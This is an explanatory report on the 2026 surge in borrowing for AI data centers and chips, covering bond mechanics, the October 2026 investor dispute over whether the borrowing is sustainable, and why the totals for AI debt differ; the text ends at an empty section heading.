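# Is the 2026 surge in AI borrowing sustainable? The dispute among investors in October 2026

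## How does lending to an AI company work, and what would make it sustainable?

AI debt is money that companies borrow, through bonds and loans, mainly to pay for the data centers, chips and electricity that artificial intelligence needs. There was little of it before 2025, because the largest cloud companies earned enough to build what they wanted. In the first nine months of 2026, technology companies borrowed about $500 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*. By October, professional investors openly disagreed about whether lending on that scale could continue. They were often arguing about different questions, because they used "sustainable" to mean at least four different things. Telling those meanings apart requires knowing who borrows, what lenders get in return, and why a loan can lose value even when the borrower makes every payment on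 time.

### From profits to borrowed money

Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. They appear to have paid for much of the first $500 billion to $600 billion of AI investment after 2023 out of retained earnings, which are profits kept from earlier years. That estimate comes from the Dallas Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank.

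Then construction spending began to grow faster than income. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, was about $380 billion in 2025 and was heading for roughly double that in 2026, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. At that pace, it would exceed the cash their operations bring in. Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, can quickly turn negative. For example, a company with $150 billion of operating cash and $100 billion of construction spending has $50 billion to spare. If its operating cash grows to $170 billion the next year but its construction spending doubles, it is $30 billion short, even though its business did better.

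A company can cover such a gap by spending its savings, selling new shares or borrowing, but savings run out. Selling shares has three drawbacks, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The prices of AI stocks swing widely, companies can sell new shares only during short periods, and each new share leaves existing owners with a smaller stake. Borrowing is also cheaper. In Quartz's *The AI boom isn't just a stock market story*, Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, put the cost of debt at roughly half that of equity.

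Aldasoro and colleagues add that debt lets a company spread the cost of a data center over its long working life. This argument suits the buildings better than the equipment inside them. Equipment makes up three quarters of the cost of a new data center, by the same paper's rule of thumb, and McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* estimates that the hourly rental price of an AI chip could drop by half or more in five years. A company that sells a 30-year bond to buy chips will still owe the full principal long after it has scrapped them.

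The companies could also have built less. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the BIS's annual report, suggests that they may not have done so because each believes only a few firms with the best technology will end up with the market. A company that believes this will keep building even when its own cash no longer covers the cost, and so will its rivals.

### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and developers

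A hyperscaler repays its lenders from businesses it already has, such as advertising, software, online retail and cloud services. According to Quartz, lenders grading these companies look first at the cash from those businesses and give the data centers little weight as collateral. A hyperscaler could therefore waste a lot of money on AI and still pay its bondholders.

A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that rents out AI chips and depends heavily on borrowed money. Capacity's *What is a neocloud, and why does it matter for digital infrastructure?* (2026) contrasts its specialized machines with the general-purpose computing that older cloud companies built their businesses on. If customers stop renting, a neocloud has no large older business to fall back on. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that some neoclouds sign 15-year leases on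 buildings while their customers commit for a few years or even a few hours. Lenders therefore ask for guarantees or collateral. CoreWeave, for example, pledged Nvidia chips to raise $8.5 billion in March 2026.

A developer finds the land and the power connection, builds the data center and leases it to a hyperscaler or a neocloud. When TeraWulf raised about $3.2 billion for one data center in October 2025, deals had grown so large that banks were reaching their own limits on lending to a single sector, Jason Miller of the bank Citizens told Quartz. Developers then had to also turn to the bond market and to private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with the borrower and normally hold them until they fall due. These loans have no daily market price that outsiders can see.

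Hyperscalers use developers and private credit to build without borrowing in their own name. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual structure. Several sponsors create a separate company and put in some of their own money. That company borrows the rest, acquires or builds a data center, leases it to the hyperscaler for many years and pays its lenders from the rent. The hyperscaler typically holds a minority stake and may give guarantees, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. Meta's $27 billion venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, has a similar structure. Its lenders depend far more on Meta's rent than on the buildings' resale value, and PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) notes that investors priced the deal closer to US government debt than to AI.

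### What a bondholder owns

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to somebody else. The company promises to pay interest, called the coupon, usually twice a year, and to return the principal on a fixed date, called the maturity. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a primer from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a company may skip a dividend to its shareholders but has a legal duty to pay its bondholders. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders are paid before shareholders. Holders of a secured bond can also seize the property that the company pledged.

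A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity, provided the company makes its payments. Investors compare it with the yield on a Treasury, a bond issued by the US government, because they treat the government as the safest borrower in dollars. The spread is the difference between the yields on a company bond and a Treasury of the same maturity. Investors measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the Treasury yields 5% and the company's bond yields 6%, the spread is 100 basis points. The spread compensates lenders mainly for the risk of default, and partly for the difficulty they may have selling the bond quickly.

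Rating agencies such as Moody's grade the risk that a borrower will default. Bonds rated BBB- or higher, or Baa3 or higher on Moody's scale, are investment grade, and many funds require that rating for anything they buy. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield or junk. In March 2026 Alphabet was rated Aa2 and Meta Aa3, both near the top of the scale, while Oracle was rated Baa2, two steps above junk, according to *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (Gerut, 2026). A downgrade to junk can force funds to sell a company's bonds even if it has never missed a payment.

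### How a bond loses value when nobody has defaulted

A buyer who pays 100 for a 30-year bond with a 6.7% coupon receives 60 payments of 3.35, one every six months, and the principal of 100 at the end. Because the price equals the principal, the yield is the same as the coupon, 6.7%.

Suppose that soon afterwards investors want 7.3% for lending to the same company for the same time. The coupon cannot change, so the price must. The new price is the present value of all the payments still to come, which means dividing each one by 1.0365 (half of 7.3% is 3.65%) once for every half-year that the buyer has to wait:

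price = 3.35/1.0365 + 3.35/1.0365² + … + 3.35/1.0365⁶⁰ + 100/1.0365⁶⁰ ≈ 92.7

The coupons account for about 81.1 of the bond's 92.7 price, and the principal, due in 30 years, for only 11.6. The company has paid everything it owed, but the first buyer's bond is worth 7.3 points less, a drop of more than a year's interest. If that buyer has to sell, they take the loss immediately. If they can hold the bond for 30 years, they will still collect every promised payment, but they will earn 6.7% a year while new buyers earn 7.3%.

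Most of the loss comes from the length of the loan. A five-year bond with the same coupon would fall only to about 97.5 after the same change in yield. Hyperscalers have borrowed for long periods, and Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* describes 20- and 30-year bonds as common in the 2026 wave.

The rise of 0.6 percentage points could have come from higher Treasury yields, perhaps because of inflation, while the spread stayed the same. Or Treasury yields could have stayed the same while investors asked for another 60 basis points to lend to this company. The bondholder loses 7.3 points either way, but only a wider spread is evidence of what lenders think of the borrower. Judging their view of an AI company from its bond's yield therefore requires subtracting the Treasury yield first.

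### What the sale of a new bond reveals

Before a company sets the terms of a new bond, its banks collect bids, which together make up the order book. According to IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, Meta drew $125 billion of orders for the $30 billion of bonds it sold in October 2025, and paid 98 basis points over Treasuries on the 30-year portion. A large order book shows that the bond found buyers easily at the price on offer. It is a poorer guide to how much more they would buy, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want.

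The borrower may also have to pay a new-issue concession, an extra yield above that of its existing bonds. Gerut cites an analysis by the fund manager Janus Henderson, which found that Alphabet and Meta had to pay 10 to 15 basis points more than on their existing debt. On $30 billion of bonds, that comes to between $30 million and $45 million a year, a small amount for either company. The concession matters more to investors who already own the borrower's bonds. When a company offers new bonds on better terms, few investors will pay the previous price for its older ones, so a company that sells bonds every few months can push down the value of its earlier debt each time.

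The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. Swap prices for hyperscalers had risen by March 2026, most of all for those with lower credit ratings. BIS attributed the rise to the volume of new debt and to doubt about whether the projects would be profitable. A rising swap price is therefore a sign of worry, though some of the rise may come from lenders who own many of one company's bonds and want protection.

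### Why lenders and shareholders judge the same company differently

Suppose a company owes its lenders 60, including interest, and its assets will be worth one of three amounts when the debt is due.

| Value of the company | Lenders receive | Shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 300 | 60 | 240 |

If a company worth 100 owes 60, its lenders are repaid first, up to 60, and shareholders keep whatever is left. A rise in the company's value from 100 to 300 multiplies the shareholders' stake by six and brings the lenders nothing. Now suppose the managers can choose between a safe plan that keeps the company's value at 100 and an AI project that is equally likely to leave it worth 300 or 40. The project would leave the company worth 170 on average. The shareholders' average return would rise from 40 to 120, while the lenders' would fall from 60 to 50. Because lenders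 can lose from a project that is a good bet for the company as a whole, they can object to the borrowing without doubting the technology. Dave Friedman, an independent analyst whom Quartz interviewed, thinks that AI works and demand for it is real, but that some of the debt rests on weakly supported assumptions about how much the equipment will be worth later and how fully customers will use it.

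A lender can protect itself with collateral or limits on further borrowing. Otherwise it can only ask for a wider spread over Treasuries. To match the return on Treasuries, the spread must roughly equal the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan lost in a default. With a spread of 100 basis points and a 60% loss in a default, the lender breaks even with Treasuries if the chance of default is about 1.7% a year. A higher chance leaves it worse off, and even at 1.7% it earns nothing extra for bearing the uncertainty.

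That spread may matter little to borrowers. John Queen, who manages bond portfolios at Capital Group, asked in Chief Investment Officer's report whether a company that expects AI to return 30% to 50% would care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points in interest. If it would not, higher yields will do little to slow the borrowing.

Aldasoro and colleagues see a warning in the gap between how lenders and shareholders priced AI companies. Private credit funds charged AI companies a spread of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged others, while share prices implied extraordinary profits. The researchers argue that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. Given the outcomes in the table, both may have been right, because shareholders pay for the chance of 300, while lenders, who would get none of it, charge for the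 chance of 40. The comparison also mixes companies of very different sizes. The AI loans averaged $169 million, whereas the best-known AI stocks belong to companies that sell tens of billions of dollars in bonds.

### Four meanings of "sustainable"

A bondholder who paid 100 for a bond now worth 92.7 can complain of a bad deal from a company in perfect health. Somebody who replies that the company is sure to repay has answered a different complaint. Investors in the dispute made four claims under the one word:

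- The borrowers can repay. AI debt is sustainable in this sense if the companies can pay interest and principal on time out of what they earn. Analysts judge this by free cash flow and by leverage, which is debt divided by a year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the last two are accounting charges that spread the cost of past investment over several years). Some, such as Anders Persson of the fund manager Nuveen, whom Gerut interviewed, also count off-balance-sheet commitments, for instance leases that have yet to begin.
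- Markets can absorb the next bonds. This requires enough buyers with money to lend, at a yield that the borrowers will accept. A buyer may admire a company and still decline, because many funds limit how much they hold of any one borrower or industry.
- Lenders are paid enough for the risk. The spread must cover the losses that lenders should expect from defaults, with something over for the chance that they have guessed wrong. Persson treats this, more than the amount of risk, as the question that matters.
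- The financial system could bear the losses. Here the test is what happens if much of the debt goes bad: whether people and businesses could still make payments, borrow, save and insure themselves, which are the tasks that the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) assigns to a financial system. For banks, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report a stress test by the International Monetary Fund, which simulates a bad downturn and checks how many banks would fall below the legal minimum of capital.

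The less cash a company has, the more it depends on being able to borrow again. Companies often repay a maturing bond with the proceeds of a new one. A hyperscaler with ample cash could repay the old bond without issuing another. A neocloud with little cash to spare needs investors to buy its new bonds. If they don't, it may default when its debt falls due, even if its chips are in full use and its customers are paying.

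## What did Wolf Richter, Alchemy Capital and other investors say in October 2026?

Borrowing became more expensive for companies selling new bonds in the first week of October 2026. The yield on the 10-year Treasury rose above 5.3%, its highest since 2002. Hürriyet Daily News reported that even Meta had to offer lenders more than 7% a year, and some riskier data center companies more than 9%. Investors had worried about AI debt for months. In October more of them said so in public, although they disagreed about who was to blame and what might go wrong.

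### Richter's charge of complacency

Wolf Richter, who writes about finance on his website Wolf Street, argued that the bond market was still complacent. In his view, lenders were chasing yield and relying on the very high share prices of AI companies to keep them safe.

Chasing yield means choosing a bond for its total return without considering how much of that return compensates for the risk of default. Suppose an insurer wants to earn 6%. When Treasuries yield 4.5%, a company bond must offer a spread of 150 basis points. When Treasuries yield 5.3%, 70 basis points are enough. The insurer still earns 6% but receives less than half as much for taking the same risk. Rising Treasury yields can therefore hold spreads down even as companies borrow more.

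Goldman Sachs (2026), one of the banks that sell these bonds, said in a video recorded in June that such buyers were earning almost 6% on bonds that paid little more than Treasuries, and that they were not worried about the companies' financial health. The bank wondered how long that could continue before the supply of bonds overwhelmed demand.

Richter had observed the same buyers in August, when Alphabet sought to borrow $20 billion to $25 billion for terms of two to 40 years. Investors placed $115 billion of orders, about five times what the company wanted. In *One Thing Is Clear about the AI Boom*, Richter (2026) wrote that investors will come if the yield is high enough. That fits his October argument. A company can find plenty of lenders at 6% or 7% even if few of them have thought hard about the risk, so strong demand does not disprove the charge of complacency.

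Richter also explained in his August article why he thought there was more risk. The big technology companies used to own few physical assets and produce enormous amounts of cash, much of which they spent buying back their own shares. They were now starting to resemble manufacturers, with money tied up in huge facilities and interest and depreciation reducing their income. Richter called this a complete change in business model. A lender who trusts Alphabet because of its record over the past 20 years is relying on a business model that, by his account, Alphabet is leaving behind.

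Richter's complaint concerns one of the four meanings of "sustainable", whether lenders are paid enough for the risk. He could be right about that even if every hyperscaler repays in full. His description does not fit every buyer, though. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* found that investors were cautious about AI-related companies but bid eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms.

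### How a high share price protects a lender

A company with valuable shares can repay its debts by selling new shares instead of relying on its profits. Existing shareholders have good reason to accept a smaller stake, because they would lose far more in a default. Lenders can therefore treat the share price as protection against default.

The protection it gives depends on how much of the company the new shareholders would own. If the company sells just enough shares to repay all its debt, their portion is the debt divided by the sum of the debt and the value of the existing shares.

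| Value of existing shares | Debt | Portion that new shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 billion | $100 billion | 4.8% |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| $400 billion | $300 billion | 43% |

In the top row, the existing owners give up very little of the company to repay the lenders. After an 80% fall in the share price, they give up a fifth of it to repay the same debt, or almost half if the debt has meanwhile tripled. These figures also assume that the share price holds during the sale. It probably would not, because buyers will offer less if they know that a company is selling shares to pay its lenders.

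In June 2026, according to Richter, Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling ordinary shares and mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend until it turns into ordinary shares. SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time that month and raised $86 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Ten days later it sought $20 billion in the bond market and raised $25 billion, at spreads below those on Oracle's bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Lenders may have taken comfort from the valuation or simply from the $86 billion of new cash, so the episode is only weak evidence for Richter's claim.

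Before selling shares, a company under pressure can take the easier step of stopping buybacks, and most hyperscalers have already done so. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together bought back $48 billion of shares in the last quarter of 2021 and $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), a Chinese-language report on data center debt. By then only Microsoft was still buying back shares regularly.

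If AI earns less than investors expect, the company has less cash to repay its lenders, and the cushion shrinks too because its shares are worth less. The fund manager Montgomery Investment Management says companies usually sell shares while the price is high and borrow once it falls. Lenders then receive the most requests for loans when the cushion is thinnest.

Borrowing by shareholders would make a fall in share prices steeper, because investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop. Richter wrote in *Is it Really Different this Time?* that AI is huge, but so is the mania that made share prices explode, and he counted leverage among the mania's causes.

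Alphabet lost roughly $500 billion of market value on October 29, according to the newsletter writer Waters (2026) in *The AI Collapse Is Here*. That is about as much as the whole technology sector had borrowed in the first nine months of the year.

Alphabet's lenders still had little reason to panic. GlobalCapital's figures from the summer show that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each held more cash than debt, so they could have repaid all of it without selling shares. Oracle had $31.9 billion of cash against $129.5 billion of debt. Its lenders and those of the neoclouds need a cushion much more. Richter's argument therefore matters less for the strongest hyperscalers than for companies with little cash to spare.

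### Alchemy and other worried investors

Alchemy Capital Management questioned roughly $240 billion of borrowing by cloud providers and said it was rethinking its strategy. The $240 billion is about half of the $500 billion that Hürriyet Daily News counted for the technology sector, and close to the $219 billion, including Alphabet's planned sale, that Richter counted in August for four companies.

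Alchemy and Richter are both skeptics, but Richter argues that lenders have not yet reacted, while Alchemy is an investor that has begun to. One firm's change of mind does not refute him, because a market can be complacent as a whole and still contain worried investors. Alchemy's shift matters mostly for whether markets can absorb the next bonds. If enough investors come to share its doubts and buy less, borrowers will have to offer better terms.

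Mark Malek, chief investment officer of the brokerage Siebert Financial, had been uneasy for longer. In December 2025, after Oracle's revenue fell short and its bond yields rose to their highest of the year, he spoke of "the inconvenient math of debt and capex" in Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025). By October 2026 he had two more worries, which he explained to Hürriyet Daily News.

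One argument was that AI borrowing could make it more expensive for the US government to borrow. An investor who would normally buy a Treasury might buy a Microsoft bond instead, so the government has to pay more to attract lenders. This also raises borrowing costs for the AI companies, because their yields rise along with the Treasury's.

Malek also worried about contagion. He thought that even a moderate slowdown in construction, or somewhat weaker revenue growth, could shock financial markets. If Oracle could not pay for something, he said, the trouble could spread across AI finance. He did not estimate how likely Oracle was to get into such difficulty.

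Chris Della Fave, a senior vice president at Post Oak Group, which advises on fundraising, was more concerned about how much debt investors had to absorb. He estimated that AI accounted for 25% of new corporate bonds, up from 4% two years earlier. A fund buying new corporate bonds in proportion to sales would therefore put a quarter of its new money into one industry. Della Fave did not expect yields to fall much even if the war against Iran and the oil market calmed down, because the AI borrowing would remain.

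Treasury yields did fall that month, though for a different reason. Waters reports that the 10-year yield went from 5.365% on October 7 to about 4.93% on October 30, while technology shares were falling sharply. The lower yield reduced the Treasury part of AI companies' borrowing costs, but the share prices that were supposed to reassure their lenders had also fallen.

Both the size and the timing of the bond sales bothered investors. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists said that AI companies were straining portfolios with borrowing that would go on for years and came with little warning. A fund manager who doesn't know that a large sale is coming can't hold back cash for it, and may have to sell other bonds to make room or skip the sale.

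Late in October, the heads of a large credit fund wrote to their investors that the technology industry might have become "too complacent" in assuming that it could draw on unlimited debt for a $5.5 trillion build-out. The economics writer Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, quotes the letter from a Bloomberg report of October 28 and does not name the fund. Richter, by contrast, thought that lenders were too relaxed about the borrowers. These views are in tension, since lenders as easygoing as Richter believed would give the industry little reason to fear running short of credit. Both could be accurate if lenders' attitudes were changing during October, or if some lenders were much more careful than others.

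Attitudes seemed to be changing. In mid-October Hoffman found, in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026), that fear and exasperation were growing noticeably among the lenders who pay for the boom. Like the fund's letter, her article is about whether markets can absorb the next bonds. By the end of November Matt Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, was also arguing in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit might determine how fast AI advances.

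Ed Zitron, a technology writer who has long argued that AI is a bubble, made the bleakest forecast. He was mainly concerned with OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI developers whose spending many data centers depend on. In *Credit Crunch*, Zitron (2026) wrote that they would need at least $50 billion of new debt every year and would probably have to raise it with junk ratings. He thought they were very unlikely to succeed. His argument casts doubt on repayment and also on demand for the debt, since many funds cannot buy junk bonds even if they want to. It applies much less to Alphabet or Microsoft, which can pay lenders from their large older businesses.

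### The optimists' case

The economist Ed Yardeni (2026), who runs an investment research firm, argued in *US MARKET CALL* that the lenders Richter called complacent were doing a good job. He published this on October 17, after a week in which AI shares had fallen sharply. He credited the "bond vigilantes", investors who discipline a borrower by selling its bonds or demanding a higher yield. Spreads were widening for borrowers he considered dodgy, such as CoreWeave and Oracle, which he took as evidence that lenders could tell good risks from bad ones.

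Yardeni's reading of the spreads makes sense if more expensive credit stops the weakest projects but not the others. A data center that will return 8% a year is worth building with money borrowed at 6%, but not at 9%. If lenders charge each borrower according to its risk, companies will cancel the least promising data centers first, and the industry can slow down without a crash. On this view, the borrowing is sustainable because lenders are paid for the risk and withhold money from companies that are unlikely to repay. A skeptic could cite the same spreads as a sign of trouble.

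How well this works depends on how much borrowers care about the cost of borrowing. As John Queen suggested, companies that expect very high returns from AI may not care much. A neocloud with thin profits has to, so the vigilantes may restrain CoreWeave while having little effect on Meta or Alphabet, which borrow far more.

For these larger borrowers, optimists can point to the cash in GlobalCapital's figures, which supports the claim that the strongest companies can repay. They can also point to investors' continued orders. Hürriyet Daily News, in the same article that carried Malek's warnings, noted that investors had so far been eager to lend to the technology giants. Those orders show that markets could absorb the bonds sold up to then, though at yields that had risen a good deal.

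The finance professionals in Huxiu's August report also thought a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis unlikely, because data center debt was small compared with the US economy and American banks were strictly regulated and had modest debts. The price of a credit default swap on Oracle had reached about 203 basis points, its highest since 2008, but they saw this as a normal repricing of a company that had changed its business.

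Other professionals were less comfortable that summer. Mallaby and Patterson report in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that almost 40% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey named the hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. The two findings can be reconciled, because a manager can name the most likely cause of a panic while thinking a panic is improbable. The survey also counts a little against Richter, since it shows that many investors had at least noticed the danger.

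Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that neoclouds rent out, was meanwhile trying to lower these companies' borrowing costs. In August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a plan with six financial institutions to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Huxiu reports that interest rates on loans secured by AI chips had already fallen from 15% to 5.9%, and that Nvidia would help by supporting the chips' residual value, meaning what they are still worth after several years of use.

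This support lowers a neocloud's cost of capital by reducing what lenders stand to lose. Suppose a lender sees a 5% chance of default each year and expects to lose 60% of the loan in a default. It needs a spread of about 300 basis points over Treasuries to match their return. If Nvidia's backing cuts the expected loss in a default to 30%, 150 basis points are enough, and the neocloud saves $15 million a year on every $1 billion it borrows. Lower interest makes repayment easier, and smaller losses should attract more lenders, so the plan could make the borrowing more sustainable in both senses.

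Critics thought the need for such a plan was itself a bad sign. *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), a post on the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, argues that lenders would not need a special consortium or Nvidia's direct involvement if the projects had proven cash flows and their chips held their value. It concludes that the industry's plans have outgrown what its customers can or will finance in the usual way.

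Banks' limits on lending to one sector are a more innocent explanation for at least part of this. A bank that has reached its limit must turn down good loans along with bad ones, so bringing in new lenders would make sense even if every project were sound. But the limits would not explain why Nvidia also has to support the value of the chips. That promise has the same weakness as the share-price cushion. Used chips are likely to lose value fastest when demand for AI computing drops, so Nvidia would have to honor its promise while its own sales were falling.

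## How much had been borrowed, and why do the totals differ?

In late July 2026, four counts of what companies had raised for AI that year were $132 billion, $225 billion, $302 billion and $489 billion. All four could be right, because they covered different companies and different ways of raising money. By October, the US Federal Reserve had a total above $680 billion. The $500 billion figure behind that month's dispute was one of many counts, and comparing it with another requires checking which borrowers, forms of borrowing and months each one covers.

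### From $132 billion to $680 billion

The $132 billion figure in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* comes from the fund manager Vanguard. It covers bonds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold in the first seven months of 2026, apparently only in the US investment-grade market, since Vanguard compared them with that market's total. By this narrow count, the five companies still borrowed more in those months than in all of 2025 ($93.3 billion), and more than six times as much as in all of 2024 ($20.1 billion).

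S&P Global, a ratings and data company, counted $225 billion by including related companies such as Nvidia, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026). Chip makers may not explain the whole difference from Vanguard's total, and some of it could be bonds that the hyperscalers sold in Europe or Asia.

S&P's market data arm also published the $302 billion figure, for the same five companies that Vanguard counted. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* explains that the figure includes money from selling new shares, which doesn't have to be repaid. If S&P counted all $85 billion of Alphabet's June share sale, at most $217 billion was debt, close to the $219 billion Richter counted for four companies in August.

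Goldman Sachs reached $489 billion by counting loans as well as bonds and including AI borrowers worldwide, Axios reports. Its total therefore includes many neoclouds and developers. The $8.5 billion that CoreWeave raised in March, for instance, was a loan at about 7%, backed by a contract with Meta, so a count of bonds leaves it out. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since arranged to lease up to $51.3 billion of chips. Such a lease commits a company to years of payments but may not appear in a count of bonds or loans.

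At the end of October, 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the global bond market, put bond sales by cloud companies and data center developers since January at nearly $368 billion, more than six times the amount a year earlier. This is well below Goldman's figure from three months earlier because it leaves out loans. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the same $368 billion but describes it as investment-grade bonds only, whereas 金融界 counts it as part of a global total that also includes junk bonds. If EconoTimes is right, the figure excludes the junk bonds of companies like CoreWeave.

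The Federal Reserve's total of more than $680 billion includes many bonds sold privately under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets companies sell bonds to large institutions without registering them with the SEC. The institutions can then trade these bonds with one another. The total excludes placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, which companies typically negotiate directly with a few investors, so it leaves out part of the private lending to AI companies. Technology companies with investment-grade credit ratings issued most of the debt the Fed counted, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Fed's report.

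The Fed's figure comes from its November financial stability report. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the report in detail in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The table lists the figure with the other counts for 2026, by date.

| Amount | Period in 2026 | Borrowers | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $302 billion | To July 22 | Five hyperscalers | Bonds and new shares | S&P, in Axios |
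| $489 billion | To July | AI borrowers worldwide | Bonds and loans | Goldman Sachs, in Axios |
| $225 billion | To July | Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | Bonds | S&P, in Ma |
| $132 billion | To July 31 | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently US investment-grade only | Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer |
| $219 billion | To August | Four large technology companies | Borrowing, including a bond sale Alphabet was still planning | Richter |
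| About $500 billion | January to September | Technology companies | Borrowing for AI data centers and chips | The news agency AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News |
| About $240 billion | Cited in October | Cloud providers | Borrowing | Alchemy |
| About $368 billion | To late October | Cloud companies and data center developers | Bonds | 金融界 |
| Over $680 billion | To October | Companies borrowing for advanced computing | Public debt and Rule 144A securities | Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg |
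| $599 billion | Estimate published in November | AI-related borrowers | Debt of several kinds | EconoTimes |

Alchemy's $240 billion is well below the Fed's total, but it is consistent with borrowing by the narrower group that worried the firm. EconoTimes puts the five hyperscalers' 2026 bonds at $228 billion to $296 billion. The $599 billion figure deserves less weight than the others because EconoTimes attributes it only to a market estimate.

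The $500 billion covers only what technology companies borrowed in the first nine months of 2026, though people sometimes misread it as everything borrowed since 2024. Goldman's figures of $322 billion for 2025 and $489 billion for the first part of 2026 already add up to $811 billion. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly issued AI debt was outstanding by October.

Sales can also rise by more than outstanding debt because companies refinance. Suppose a developer takes out a one-year loan of $1 billion to start building, then sells a $1 billion bond to repay it. A count of the year's bonds and loans rises by $2 billion, though the developer owes only $1 billion. Annual sales therefore measure how much investors had to lend, but overstate how much borrowers' debt has grown.

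### What share of the bond market is AI?

Estimates of AI's share of new bonds in 2026 range from about 6% to 31%. They depend as much on the size of the market used for comparison as on the amount of AI debt.

The Fed's 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, is a share of investment-grade corporate borrowing excluding banks and other financial firms. Financial firms are usually the largest corporate borrowers, so leaving them out makes any other industry's share look bigger. If AI companies sell $100 billion of bonds, other non-financial companies $300 billion and banks $400 billion, AI's share is 25% without the banks and 12.5% with them.

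Vanguard counted only five borrowers and included banks' bonds in the market total. By that measure, the five accounted for 11% of new US investment-grade bonds, up from 2% in 2024. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be around 8% of the global investment-grade corporate total and more than twice their sales in 2025.

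The lowest figure for AI's share, 5.6%, comes from dividing the $368 billion reported in 金融界 by the $6.61 trillion that companies, financial institutions and governments together had raised. The same report ranks Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. The US government is missing from the top of that list, so the ranking evidently leaves out most of the bonds that governments sell at auction. Including those bonds would make AI's share smaller.

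Although their share was low, cloud companies and developers were responsible for about a third of the growth in global bond sales over the previous year. Their increase was bigger than that of any other non-financial industry and twice that of governments. Investors therefore had to find more money for bonds in 2026 than in 2025, and about a third of the extra was for AI.

### Did borrowing collapse before October?

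In mid-October the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) published a chart in *AI* showing that global AI debt sales had fallen 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. If the chart is correct, investors began arguing about the surge just after borrowing had slowed sharply.

The running totals suggest that borrowing slowed after July. Goldman's $489 billion by late July is about $73 billion a month. If the $599 billion published in late November measures the same kinds of debt, companies borrowed only another $110 billion in the next four months, or about $27 billion a month, which would fit a very weak September. The Fed's total implies a milder slowdown. Companies would have had to borrow more than $60 billion a month for the total to rise from $489 billion in July to $680 billion in October, though some of the difference must come from what the Fed and Goldman count.

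According to 金融界, Morgan Stanley also described the two months before November as volatile for bond sales and expected a clear recovery in November. A slowdown is therefore likely, but the 80% figure rests on a single chart. Monthly figures vary widely because a few companies borrow such large amounts. Meta's $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 exceeded global AI borrowing in September 2026, by Parekh's numbers. A low monthly total may mean only that two or three hyperscalers had raised what they needed earlier in the summer.

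Some companies were finding it harder to raise money. On October 8, Firmus, an operator of AI data centers, withdrew a planned $5 billion share listing in Australia and said it would look for private capital. Nscale, another data center company, was still waiting to sell shares to the public but raised $3.36 billion through convertible notes, which are debts that lenders can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, concluded from such deals that companies could still raise money, but at a higher cost and with more conditions.

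The "surge" that investors debated in October was therefore the year's accumulated borrowing. The cost of borrowing rose that month, but new bond sales may well have been lower than in June.

### Promises that do not count as debt

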